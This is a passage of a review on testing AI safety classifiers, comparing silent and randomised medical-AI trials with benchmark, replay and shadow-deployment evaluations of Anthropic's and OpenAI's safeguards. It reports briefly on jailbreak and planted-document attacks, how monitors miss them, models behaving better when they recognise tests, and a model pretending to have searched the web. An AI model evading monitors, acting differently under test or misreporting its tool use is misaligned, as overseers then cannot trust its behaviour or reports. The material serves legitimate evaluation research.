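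| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| With the child's age and the side of the kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| Images only, saved as JPEG files | First silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 74% |
| Images only, saved as JPEG files, retrained with the first trial's scans | Second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 48% |

The researchers suspected three differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% instead of 36%. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Putting the new images through the same processing steps made little difference until the team also saved the results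 as JPEGs and reloaded them, which raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.84. Adding age and side after that raised it by only another 0.01.

Kwong and colleagues report correcting all three differences, but in their results almost all of the recovery came from changing the file format. JPEG compression alters the fine detail of an image, and the model presumably depended on those alterations. Clinicians would have been unlikely to look for this, and testing on more of the old JPEG files could not have revealed it.

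The repair restored the model's AUROC, which measures ranking, but the threshold still needed adjusting for live data. In the second silent trial, with 711 new kidney scans from 202 patients, the model flagged 48% of unobstructed kidneys, compared with 31% in the original test. It also caught 99% of obstructed kidneys when the team had aimed for 90%, so a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms.

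A safety classifier could fail in the same way if the live product shortened long conversations or arranged the messages differently from the test system. If the fault made the classifier flag everything, the developer would see it in the flag rate within minutes, without needing labels. A fault that made it flag nothing could be mistaken for good performance, but sending some known harmful requests through the live system during a shadow deployment would expose it.

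Kwong and colleagues also checked whether the software would be practical. It produced a prediction in less than a minute, and 68% of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire supported using AI in their child's care. Many silent trials are narrower. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them, from 16 countries according to *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for running such trials in pathology. Researchers widely reported technical measures such as AUROC but often overlooked how people would use the software, according to a summary of the review in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. The review team also found huge variation in how researchers ran the trials and no clear guidelines for them, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Even in medicine, then, readers learn very little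 from a developer's statement that software was tested in shadow mode.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Silent running doesn't test how people act on the software's output. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google researchers studied this in eye screening in Thailand. Nurses photographed the backs of patients' eyes, and a Google system checked the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months, observed the screening and interviewed the nurses.

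Lighting varied between clinics, and some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. The system classed many of these as "ungradable", sometimes when the nurse thought the picture was good enough. Under the original protocol, every patient with an ungradable photograph went to an eye specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day's lost work for someone with healthy eyes. According to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the team changed the protocol so that specialists first reviewed the photograph and the patient's records. Poor internet connections also delayed screening and forced some clinics to reschedule appointments, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

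*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a related study of 7,651 patients, found that the system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. But the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in Thailand for poor quality, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. A clinic that knew only the system's accuracy on readable photographs would not know that it might have to make other arrangements for a third of its patients.

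A silent trial in the same clinics could have counted the ungradable photographs and perhaps timed the uploads. It could not have shown how these problems affected nurses and patients, because nobody would have waited for a result or made a wasted journey because of one. It would also have missed that nurses could refer patients sooner when they saw a positive result immediately.

Shadow deployment also can't show how a slow classifier affects users, because its decisions have no effect yet. Once the classifier can block answers, the developer has to decide whether to hold each answer until the score arrives, and what to do if the score never arrives or the classifier cannot read an attached file. Sending all such cases to a weaker model would repeat the problem with the original Thai protocol, in which patients bore the consequences of the system's uncertainty.

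### A randomised trial of mammography

Observing clinics can reveal problems, but showing whether patients are better off requires a comparison group. The Swedish MASAI trial included one for breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk, used that estimate to assign her mammogram to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas on the image. A silent trial could have tested the risk scores, but not how well radiologists read mammograms with the marks in front of them or how much they would miss when reading alone.

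*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76. The trial aimed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it succeeded because the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The 12% reduction in interval cancers could easily be due to chance.

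Recall was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that with AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it.

Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. For the AI group, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its recall would still have been about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and some of those might never have caused harm. The position paper argues against overdiagnosis as the explanation because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive. Longer follow-up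 would be better evidence, and until then the count of interval cancers is a safer guide than recall.

Developers have no equivalent of that count, because undetected misuse may never come to anyone's attention, whereas a woman with an undetected cancer will usually become ill and see a doctor. Misuse may also be far rarer than interval cancers, which would make it harder to measure. MASAI had only about 175 interval cancers to compare among more than 100,000 women, which is why its confidence interval is so wide. England began a larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women, in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

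### The usual sequence and the products that skip it

Medical researchers now broadly agree on the order of these tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of software for choosing heart drugs, sets out a typical version. Researchers first test the model on stored records, then on records from other hospitals and later years. They next run a silent trial, followed by a small live study of how clinicians use the output, much like the one in Thailand. After that they run a randomised trial, and they keep monitoring the software once it is in routine use. This order limits the harm from each kind of failure. The Toronto team found its file-format problem before any doctor could act on a prediction, whereas the hospitals using Epic's first model had been receiving its alerts for some time when the Michigan results came out.

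Few products go through the whole sequence. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 AI medical devices. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026). They also found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 commercial products for reading eye images. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence, and only 38% of the published studies were carried out independently of the manufacturer.

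A device without a published trial may still work, and software that only measures something on a scan probably needs less evidence than software that decides who sees a doctor. But *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* points out that detailed validation standards already exist and that researchers apply them inconsistently because hardly anyone enforces them. Lack of guidance is therefore a poor excuse for the missing evidence. Hospitals also don't always stop using a product after a bad result. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model.

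## What benchmarks and replayed conversations predict about live use

Safety benchmarks are often further removed from practice than tests of hospital software on stored records, which at least come from real patients. Benchmark builders usually pool several public datasets, some of harmful prompts and some of ordinary ones. The harmful prompts may be requests that researchers wrote for the purpose, jailbreaks they collected online or attacks a language model generated. The ordinary prompts may be office emails or general-knowledge questions. Each source has its own style, and the proportions in the pooled collection do not reflect how often each kind of request occurs in a real product.

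### Learning the dataset instead of the harm

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much pooling datasets can inflate scores. The benchmark combined 18 datasets into about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the resulting 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. A classifier can score well on such a collection without recognising harm. For example, one harmless dataset consists of emails from the energy company Enron, so a classifier can learn to treat anything that resembles an office email as safe.

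Fomin trained probes on the activations of four language models and tested them in two ways. The usual test uses prompts held back from every dataset. The stricter test uses a whole dataset that was left out of training, and is repeated for each dataset in turn. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on the stricter one. This means the probe ranked a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one 0.4% of the time on the usual test and 8.8% on the stricter one. Across the four models, the AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower on the stricter test.

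A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, so the shortcut was available. But one-sided datasets do not explain the whole gap, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as giving some samples more weight in training, but none closed the gap.

Production traffic is always a dataset that the benchmark left out, so the stricter figure is more relevant. That figure may still be too high, because research datasets probably resemble each other more than they resemble real users' requests.

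Tests of commercial products illustrate such shortcuts. In early 2025, researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, ran BELLS, a benchmark that separately varies whether a question is harmful and whether it comes inside a jailbreak. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, most of the specialised detectors tested flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but often passed a plain question about how to make a bomb. In some of the most dangerous categories, two of the products caught none of the plainly worded harmful questions. These detectors would score very well on a benchmark where every harmful question comes in a jailbreak template and no harmless one does.

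Even the overall BELLS score partly hides this problem. It omits harmless questions in jailbreak templates because the researchers considered them ambiguous, so a product can flag all of them without lowering its score. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's classifiers or the monitoring systems of other leading AI companies, because outsiders have no access to them.

A classifier's benchmark score sometimes depends on a single habit of the benchmark's builders. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) studied filters that look for planted documents, which attackers write to mislead a chatbot that searches a document collection. The code for one widely used attack pastes the target question at the start of each planted document. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only that question, the search still retrieved 93% of the documents, but the share that one published filter missed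 rose from 19% to 76%.

### Accuracy and the mix of cases

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, depends heavily on how many of the cases are harmful. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reviews the actions of AI agents. The classifier was 85.2% accurate on 11,909 content-safety cases but flagged more than half of the safe ones.

| | Content safety | Cybersecurity |
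|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.2% | 93.8% |
| Safe cases flagged | 54.3% | 3.2% |
| Unsafe cases missed | 1.8% | 21.2% |
| Unsafe share of the cases (implied by the rows above) | 75% | 17% |
| Accuracy of a trivial classifier | 75% (flags everything) | 83% (flags nothing) |

The fourth row can be calculated from the first three. If a share *u* of the content cases is unsafe, the classifier gets 98.2% of that share right and 45.7% of the rest, so 0.982*u* + 0.457(1 − *u*) = 0.852, which gives *u* = 0.75. Because only a quarter of the cases were safe, the false alarms had a limited effect on accuracy. If only 1% of the cases had been unsafe, the same classifier would have been about 46% accurate. The cybersecurity cases have the opposite imbalance, so accuracy was high even though the classifier missed a fifth of the unsafe cases.

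Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of cases can hide an important weakness. But their abstract reports an accuracy of 93.7% on a smaller set of 7,033 cases, while the 54.3% figure appears in an appendix. The classifier also scored 100% on eight of the 15 content datasets. It flags so many safe cases that it could hardly have done this unless those datasets contained few or no safe cases.

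Easy negatives, harmless cases that look nothing like the harmful ones, also inflate scores. In one of the cybersecurity tests, the classifier judges whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. It classified 96.9% of individual functions correctly. On a version of the test that pairs each flawed function with its repaired counterpart, its accuracy was 50.0%, no better than guessing. Finding flawed code is a different task from detecting misuse, but a misuse benchmark could likewise pair each dangerous request with the most similar request that the policy allows.

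### Test prompts that the classifier has already seen

A classifier may also score well because its training data included the test. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that after training a guard model, its developers compared each benchmark with all 736,803 texts in the training data. They found that 21.3% of the test prompts in the Aegis-2.0 benchmark overlapped with the training data, and 176 of the 1,964 prompts appeared there word for word. The overlap was 3.2% for the ToxicChat benchmark and 0.42% for OpenAI's moderation benchmark. These overlaps remained even though the developers had removed texts that overlapped heavily with test prompts at some stages. Without such an audit, readers cannot tell which benchmark scores to discount.

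In an extreme example from *GuardNet* (2026), a widely used detector had a perfect F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a benchmark that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts from the newer JailbreakBench, its F1 score was zero, meaning it caught none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. Another possible reason is that its makers built the detector to recognise prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, whereas JailbreakBench lists plainly worded harmful requests. Under either explanation, the perfect score did not predict how the detector would perform on different prompts.

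In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. About half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as academic research or corporate work. The model with the best overall accuracy, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones.

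The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains part of that fall. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, compared with roughly 40% of the public ones, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored about 40% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. But the mix cannot explain the whole drop, because the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts imply that Qwen3Guard's recall must have fallen from at least 84% to at most 36%. Young suspects that the model had seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many public benchmarks consist largely of blatant requests.

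IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts. It was also one of two guard models that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it, a failure that accuracy scores would not show.

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

AUROC does not depend on the proportion of cases that are harmful. But it summarises performance over every possible threshold, including many that no product could use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites privacy research in which some methods for identifying whose data a model was trained on looked strong on average but identified nobody at realistic thresholds.

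*Beyond AUROC* (2026) found a similar weakness in jailbreak detectors that compare a model's internal activations on a prompt with those on a bank of reference prompts. The researchers set a threshold intended to flag 5% of harmless prompts. On a Mistral model, the detection rate for one type of attack ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference prompts they drew, even with the same test prompts. The overall AUROC changed relatively little between draws.

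A classifier can also keep its ranking ability while its threshold stops working. Kumar and Sahaym padded planted documents with shuffled words until they were as long as normal ones, then tested them on a filter they had built. The filter still had an AUROC of 0.953, but at its existing threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted documents. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean documents, it missed 32%. The threshold therefore caused most of the misses, and a developer can change it more easily than the classifier. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, the detector with the better ranking ability caught only 68% of attacks at a threshold that the researchers had chosen to catch 80%.

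Many publications leave out the figures that would expose such failures. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 evaluations of filters for planted documents and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. An evaluator of a safety classifier should ask for its false-positive rate and its recall on each type of attack, both measured at the threshold the product uses.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

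A much-quoted benchmark result comes from Anthropic's February 2025 announcement of its first Constitutional Classifiers. The company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built their test by combining known jailbreak techniques with disguises such as ciphers and translation, and using them to ask ten questions about chemical weapons. They then discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training. This filtering makes the test harder, but it also helps explain why 86% of the prompts succeeded against the unguarded model, so that figure is not an estimate of how often real attackers succeed.

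To avoid overstating the classifiers' performance, the team set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, including some new jailbreaks. But they chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, so the 4.4% may be slightly optimistic.

The effect on ordinary users varied enormously between versions of the system:

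| Version | What it blocked | Evidence on attacks | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Two months of red teaming | Refused about 44% of traffic |
| Improved | The same | Rerun of a sample of the red-team attacks | False-positive rate of about 1.74% |
| Improved | Chemical weapons only | The 86% to 4.4% result | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |

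Anthropic's announcement said that the prototype refused too many harmless queries, but the 44% refusal rate appears only in the paper. No company could offer a product that refused almost half of what people asked, and a test with only attacks would not have revealed the problem. The table also shows that the strongest evidence from human attackers and the lowest refusal rate come from different systems, so combining them would be a mistake.

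The 0.38-point increase amounts to 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. The third version's narrower scope may account for much of the difference from 1.74%, since a classifier that covers only chemical weapons has fewer harmless topics to misclassify as forbidden.

### Using WildChat in place of production traffic

Developers often have to choose a threshold before they can test a classifier on production traffic, and several have used WildChat as a substitute. WildChat contains conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Those people may differ from the users of a current product, and they were using older models.

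Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates for two systems on both WildChat and production traffic. The older system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The newer one, which guarded Claude Opus 4, used a single exchange classifier. Both were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the older system refused 0.073% of queries and the newer one refused 0.038%.

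WildChat therefore overstated the flag rate by a factor of about 1.4 for one system and 2.6 for the other. On 10 million queries, a developer expecting 10,000 refusals would have seen 7,300 or 3,800. These estimates are close enough to rule out a failure like the 44% prototype, but too imprecise for planning how many reviewers to hire.

Both errors were in the users' favour, but a developer willing to refuse 0.1% of production traffic could have set a lower threshold and presumably caught more misuse. The WildChat results also didn't predict that one system would refuse almost twice as many queries as the other. The two systems guarded different models, whose users may have asked for different things, so the difference could come from the classifiers, the traffic or both.

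Two other systems in the paper offer less clean comparisons. One refused 0.036% of production queries, but the team had set only its second stage, running alone, to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The other is the final system, whose 0.05% rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025. Two clean comparisons are too few to show whether WildChat usually overstates the flag rate. Neither measures recall, because both count refused queries without establishing which were harmful.

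### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A company can avoid some of these problems by using its own recent conversations. In July 2026, Williams and colleagues published the most detailed test so far of how well this works, covering about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. They randomly sample messages that users sent to the old model, keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
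2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the company has not seen before.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for an AI grader, which counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. Those rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

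The researchers tracked 20 categories of disallowed content, including hateful content and lying to the user about the use of tools. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

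Three of the six changes that the curated prompts failed to predict concerned extremism. None of the models had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation would score 9 of 10 and the curated prompts 7 of 10, so a good part of the simulation's lead came from extremism prompts that had become too easy to be informative. When the researchers counted changes of every size, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the curated prompts in 16.

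The simulation did less well against a simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the latest of the four releases, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but not significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, so this is a reason to use the simulation as a warning of large changes rather than as a precise estimate.

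The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own earlier conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its real replies had to come from the simulated environment. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault, since corrected, was that the simulation generated replies with a different system from the one in the live product.

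The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave more, which is only a little better than chance. The average error is similar in size to the errors in Anthropic's flag rates, although the two companies measured different things.

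Realistic conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the results too favourable. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. It relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

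The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The original forecasts did not clearly beat the curated prompts (p = 0.13). The revised ones did (p = 0.006), but the result weakened (p = 0.047) after the team corrected errors in the comparison figures. Williams and colleagues report all of this and say that readers should not treat the final result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

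### Lessons for forecasting a classifier's behaviour

The study measured model behavior, not classifier performance. If a classifier reads only prompts, the forecast of how often it will flag conversations can be wrong only if the traffic changes or the replay differs technically from the live product. If it reads replies, the forecast also depends on the simulated replies, so errors in OpenAI's simulation matter too.

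In both cases, the developer should check the replay system before trusting its results. OpenAI's method is easy to adapt for this. The developer runs the current classifier on stored conversations and compares its flags with those it raised when the conversations were live. Any difference points to a fault in the replay, much like the image format that distorted the Toronto kidney model's results. The developer should also use recent traffic where possible, write down the forecast before launch and compare it with the simplest alternative, that the new classifier will flag as much as the old one.

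The finding about tests that look like tests applies less directly to a small classifier, which presumably does not detect that it is being tested, although Fomin showed that it can learn the style of a test set. But if the model it guards recognises a test prompt and refuses, a classifier that reads replies never receives the harmful answer it is supposed to catch. The measured recall would then describe a situation that may be uncommon in live use.

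The agreement between forecast and outcome is not evidence of high recall either. OpenAI used the same grader for both, so misbehaviour the grader could not recognise would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate. A developer who used one reference model to label both replayed and live conversations would have the same problem.

Sample size is also a limit. The check on GPT-5.4 used about 700,000 samples, and the researchers calculated that it would reliably reveal a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least three times in 100,000. If misuse occurred once in 100,000 conversations, as in the worked example with 10 million conversations, a random sample of 700,000 would contain about seven harmful ones. If the classifier caught six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 42% to more than 99%, even with perfect reference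 labels.

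## Running a classifier silently on live traffic

Replay can mislead a developer if stored conversations leave out part of the traffic or the test system differs from the live one. A shadow deployment avoids most of these problems because the classifier scores current requests inside the live product. It is also the last test a developer can run on real traffic before the classifier's mistakes can affect users.

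### Planning the run

The developer first writes down a question and a pass mark. The question needs to specify the product, the threshold and the unit of counting, for example whether the classifier would flag fewer than 0.1% of conversations in the consumer chat app. The pass mark needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a classifier disconnected by a fault would flag nothing and stay under any upper limit.

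Next, the developer freezes everything that affects the score, including the classifier, its threshold, the written policy and the template that arranges each conversation for scoring. A probe also depends on the model whose activations it reads, so updating that model partway through would in effect start a new experiment. If something has to be repaired, the developer should report the results from before and after the repair separately.

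The plan then lists the products, customer types and languages that the run covers, along with each exclusion and its share of requests. During the run, the developer should compare the number of scored requests with an independent count, such as billing records, to find any traffic that the classifier never received.

The length of the run depends partly on how many flags the developer needs. If flags occur independently, the 95% margin of error on a count of *n* flags is roughly 2/√*n* of the count, so the developer can estimate the flag rate to within about 20% from 100 flags and about 10% from 400. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the developer needs 800,000 conversations to get 400 flags. A sample of 5,000 would contain 2.5 flags on average, and about one sample in twelve would contain none. A popular product might supply 800,000 conversations in a day, but the run should still last several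 weeks to capture differences between weekdays and weekends and between term time and holidays. Flags also tend to come in bursts from the same person, which widens the true margin of error, so the developer should count flagged accounts as well as flagged conversations.

The log should record every score as well as every decision, so that the developer can later work out how many conversations any other threshold would have flagged. In a two-stage system, the second classifier scores only the conversations that the first one sends it, so the log has no second-stage scores for the rest. During a shadow run, the developer can also send the second classifier a small random sample of those remaining conversations to see whether the first stage is discarding any that the second would have flagged. The log should also record timeouts, which could otherwise be mistaken for harmless conversations.

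People will need to read some of the conversations to judge which flags were right and what the classifier missed. The developer should sample these conversations at random as the traffic arrives, before the product's deletion rules remove them. Some should come from flagged conversations, some from just below the threshold and some from everything else. If the log records each conversation's chance of selection, the developer can weight the labelled results to represent all the traffic.

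Finally, the plan sets a fixed end date, because a developer who stops as soon as the flag rate looks good will tend to stop in a week when it looks good by chance. The plan should let the run end early only if the flag rate is so far from the forecast that it suggests a technical fault, or if there is evidence of misuse too serious to leave the classifier silent.

### Anthropic's run in December 2025

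Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system's probe uses Sonnet 4.5's activations to score every exchange. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

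The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what reached it. The run also gave a realistic measure of the computation the system needed, which was about an eighth of what an earlier version used. That version's first stage was a language model that sent on about 10% of traffic. These measurements require no labeling, and a benchmark could not provide them because they depend on what users ask.

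The 0.05% is a flag rate, not a measured false-positive rate, because Cunningham and colleagues do not report that anyone checked whether the flags were correct. If misuse is rare, the flag rate is an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If half the flags were correct, the false-positive rate would be about 0.025%. Anthropic's summary presents the upper limit as a measured rate.

That limit is more reassuring for the average user than for scientists. Sharma and colleagues found that their 2025 classifiers increased false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. In offline tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. Neither result shows the false-positive rate among working chemists in December 2025, which could be many times the average.

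Cunningham and colleagues also do not give the number of queries in the run, the products it covered, or whether an older classifier was already blocking requests at the time. Professional use may have been unusually low in late December. According to the paper's appendix, the refusal rates for all its systems came from the first week after deployment, which does not fit a month-long shadow run.

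### Comparing 0.38%, 0.073% and 0.05%

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic's summary calls the change an 87% drop. But the 0.38% is a poor baseline because it was only the increase in refusals over having no classifiers, and that increase could have been due to chance.

The 2026 paper also gives the figure of 0.073% for the older two-classifier system, which it calls "last-generation". The three figures differ in almost every respect:

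| | 2025 system | "Last-generation" system | Final 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 0.38% | 0.073% | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Extra refusals compared with no classifiers | Queries refused | Queries that the system would have refused |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations | Number of queries not given | Number of queries not given |
| Target | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The same four |
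| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Flags allowed on WildChat when setting thresholds | Up to 5% of single-turn queries | 0.1% | Not given |

The last-generation system covered more kinds of weapon than the 2025 system, which should have led to more refusals, but its figure is only a fifth as high. Different thresholds are a likely reason. Sharma and colleagues allowed their system to flag up to 5% of single-turn WildChat queries, with a tighter limit for longer conversations. Cunningham and colleagues allowed 0.1%. Much of the fall from 0.38% therefore probably came from higher thresholds and other changes made before the new design.

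The final system's flag rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than 0.073%, but up to 39% higher than the rates for the two intermediate systems, which refused 0.038% and 0.036% of queries. The 87% could also understate the improvement. The 2025 version that covered all four kinds of weapon had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, and a fall from there to 0.05% would be a 97% reduction. Because the result depends so much on the baseline, a developer who wants to show that a new classifier bothers users less should run the old and new versions on the same traffic in the same weeks and count their flags in the same way.

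### Two smaller runs

*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether an AI agent's actions would harm the company that deployed it, for instance by sending confidential data to an outsider. The monitor ran silently for 11 days beside an existing rule-based system and scored 30,204 calls. The two systems agreed on 99.47% of the calls, but this figure is almost meaningless, because two systems that let nearly everything through will nearly always agree.

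The roughly 160 calls on which the two systems disagreed are more informative. Zhang and Jiang report that the new monitor caught 157 harmful calls that the old system had let through, and wrongly flagged four harmless ones. If these judgements are correct, about 98% of its additional flags were right. However, the monitor's developer did the review, read only a sample of the 157 and knew the monitor's verdict on each call. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge that this could have biased the judgements. The result would be much more credible if an outside reviewer had judged the disputed calls mixed with ordinary ones, without seeing the verdicts.

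They also do not report checking the calls that both systems let through, and there is reason to suspect that some of them should have been stopped. The monitor stopped only 4 of 27 attacks on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks that hijack agents with planted instructions. It still became the main safeguard in the live system after the shadow run.

In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) took more precautions against wishful thinking. Wu's detector looks for fabricated content in an AI system's output, not for misuse, but the protocol would suit a safety classifier too. Before reading the shadow data, Wu registered three conditions for switching the detector on. The detector had to have no unfixed false alarm of a kind that would recur, cost almost nothing on quiet days, and have either made at least one confirmed detection or raised no alarms at all.

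On its first run, the detector misclassified a star-rating field used by about ten sources as repetitive filler text. Wu fixed this the same day. The registered 26-day window opened the next day and passed without an alarm, so the result applies only to the repaired detector.

The detector met all three conditions, but the last one allowed it to pass without detecting anything. In offline tests, it had caught all six examples of known fabrications and none of four new kinds, so the absence of alarms was no evidence that the output was free of new kinds. A better condition would have required it to catch examples planted in the live system. It also raised no alarms in its first 12 observed days of live use, and Wu reported its precision as undefined rather than claiming it had made no mistakes. Wu had set the rules for analysing the live period before reading its data but five days after the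 period began, which is a weaker safeguard than setting them in advance.

The most useful findings came from checking the equipment before switching the detector on. Wu found that the detector's automated tests had been writing invented failures into the production record for about two months. The setting meant to switch the detector on also never reached the program, so without the check it would have stayed silent while its owner believed it was live.

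### What changes once the classifier can block

A shadow run tests how a classifier scores traffic, but not whether the system blocks what the classifier flags. On the first day of live use, Wu found that the detector's alarms arrived too late to lower the quality scores as intended. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem during red teaming, when one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The real cause was a fault that let up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of text, reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. A shadow deployment could not have exposed this fault, because its users receive every answer in full. The developer has to test blocking separately, for instance on staff accounts.

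Conversations also continue past the point where a live block would have ended them. Suppose someone asks ten questions in one conversation and the third is about making a toxin. If a live classifier flags the third question and ends the conversation, it records one flag in three queries. If the same classifier runs silently and reads the whole conversation each time, it might flag the third question and all seven that follow, which is eight flags in ten queries. Its flag rate per query is then more than twice as high. Counting only the first flag in each conversation removes much of the difference.

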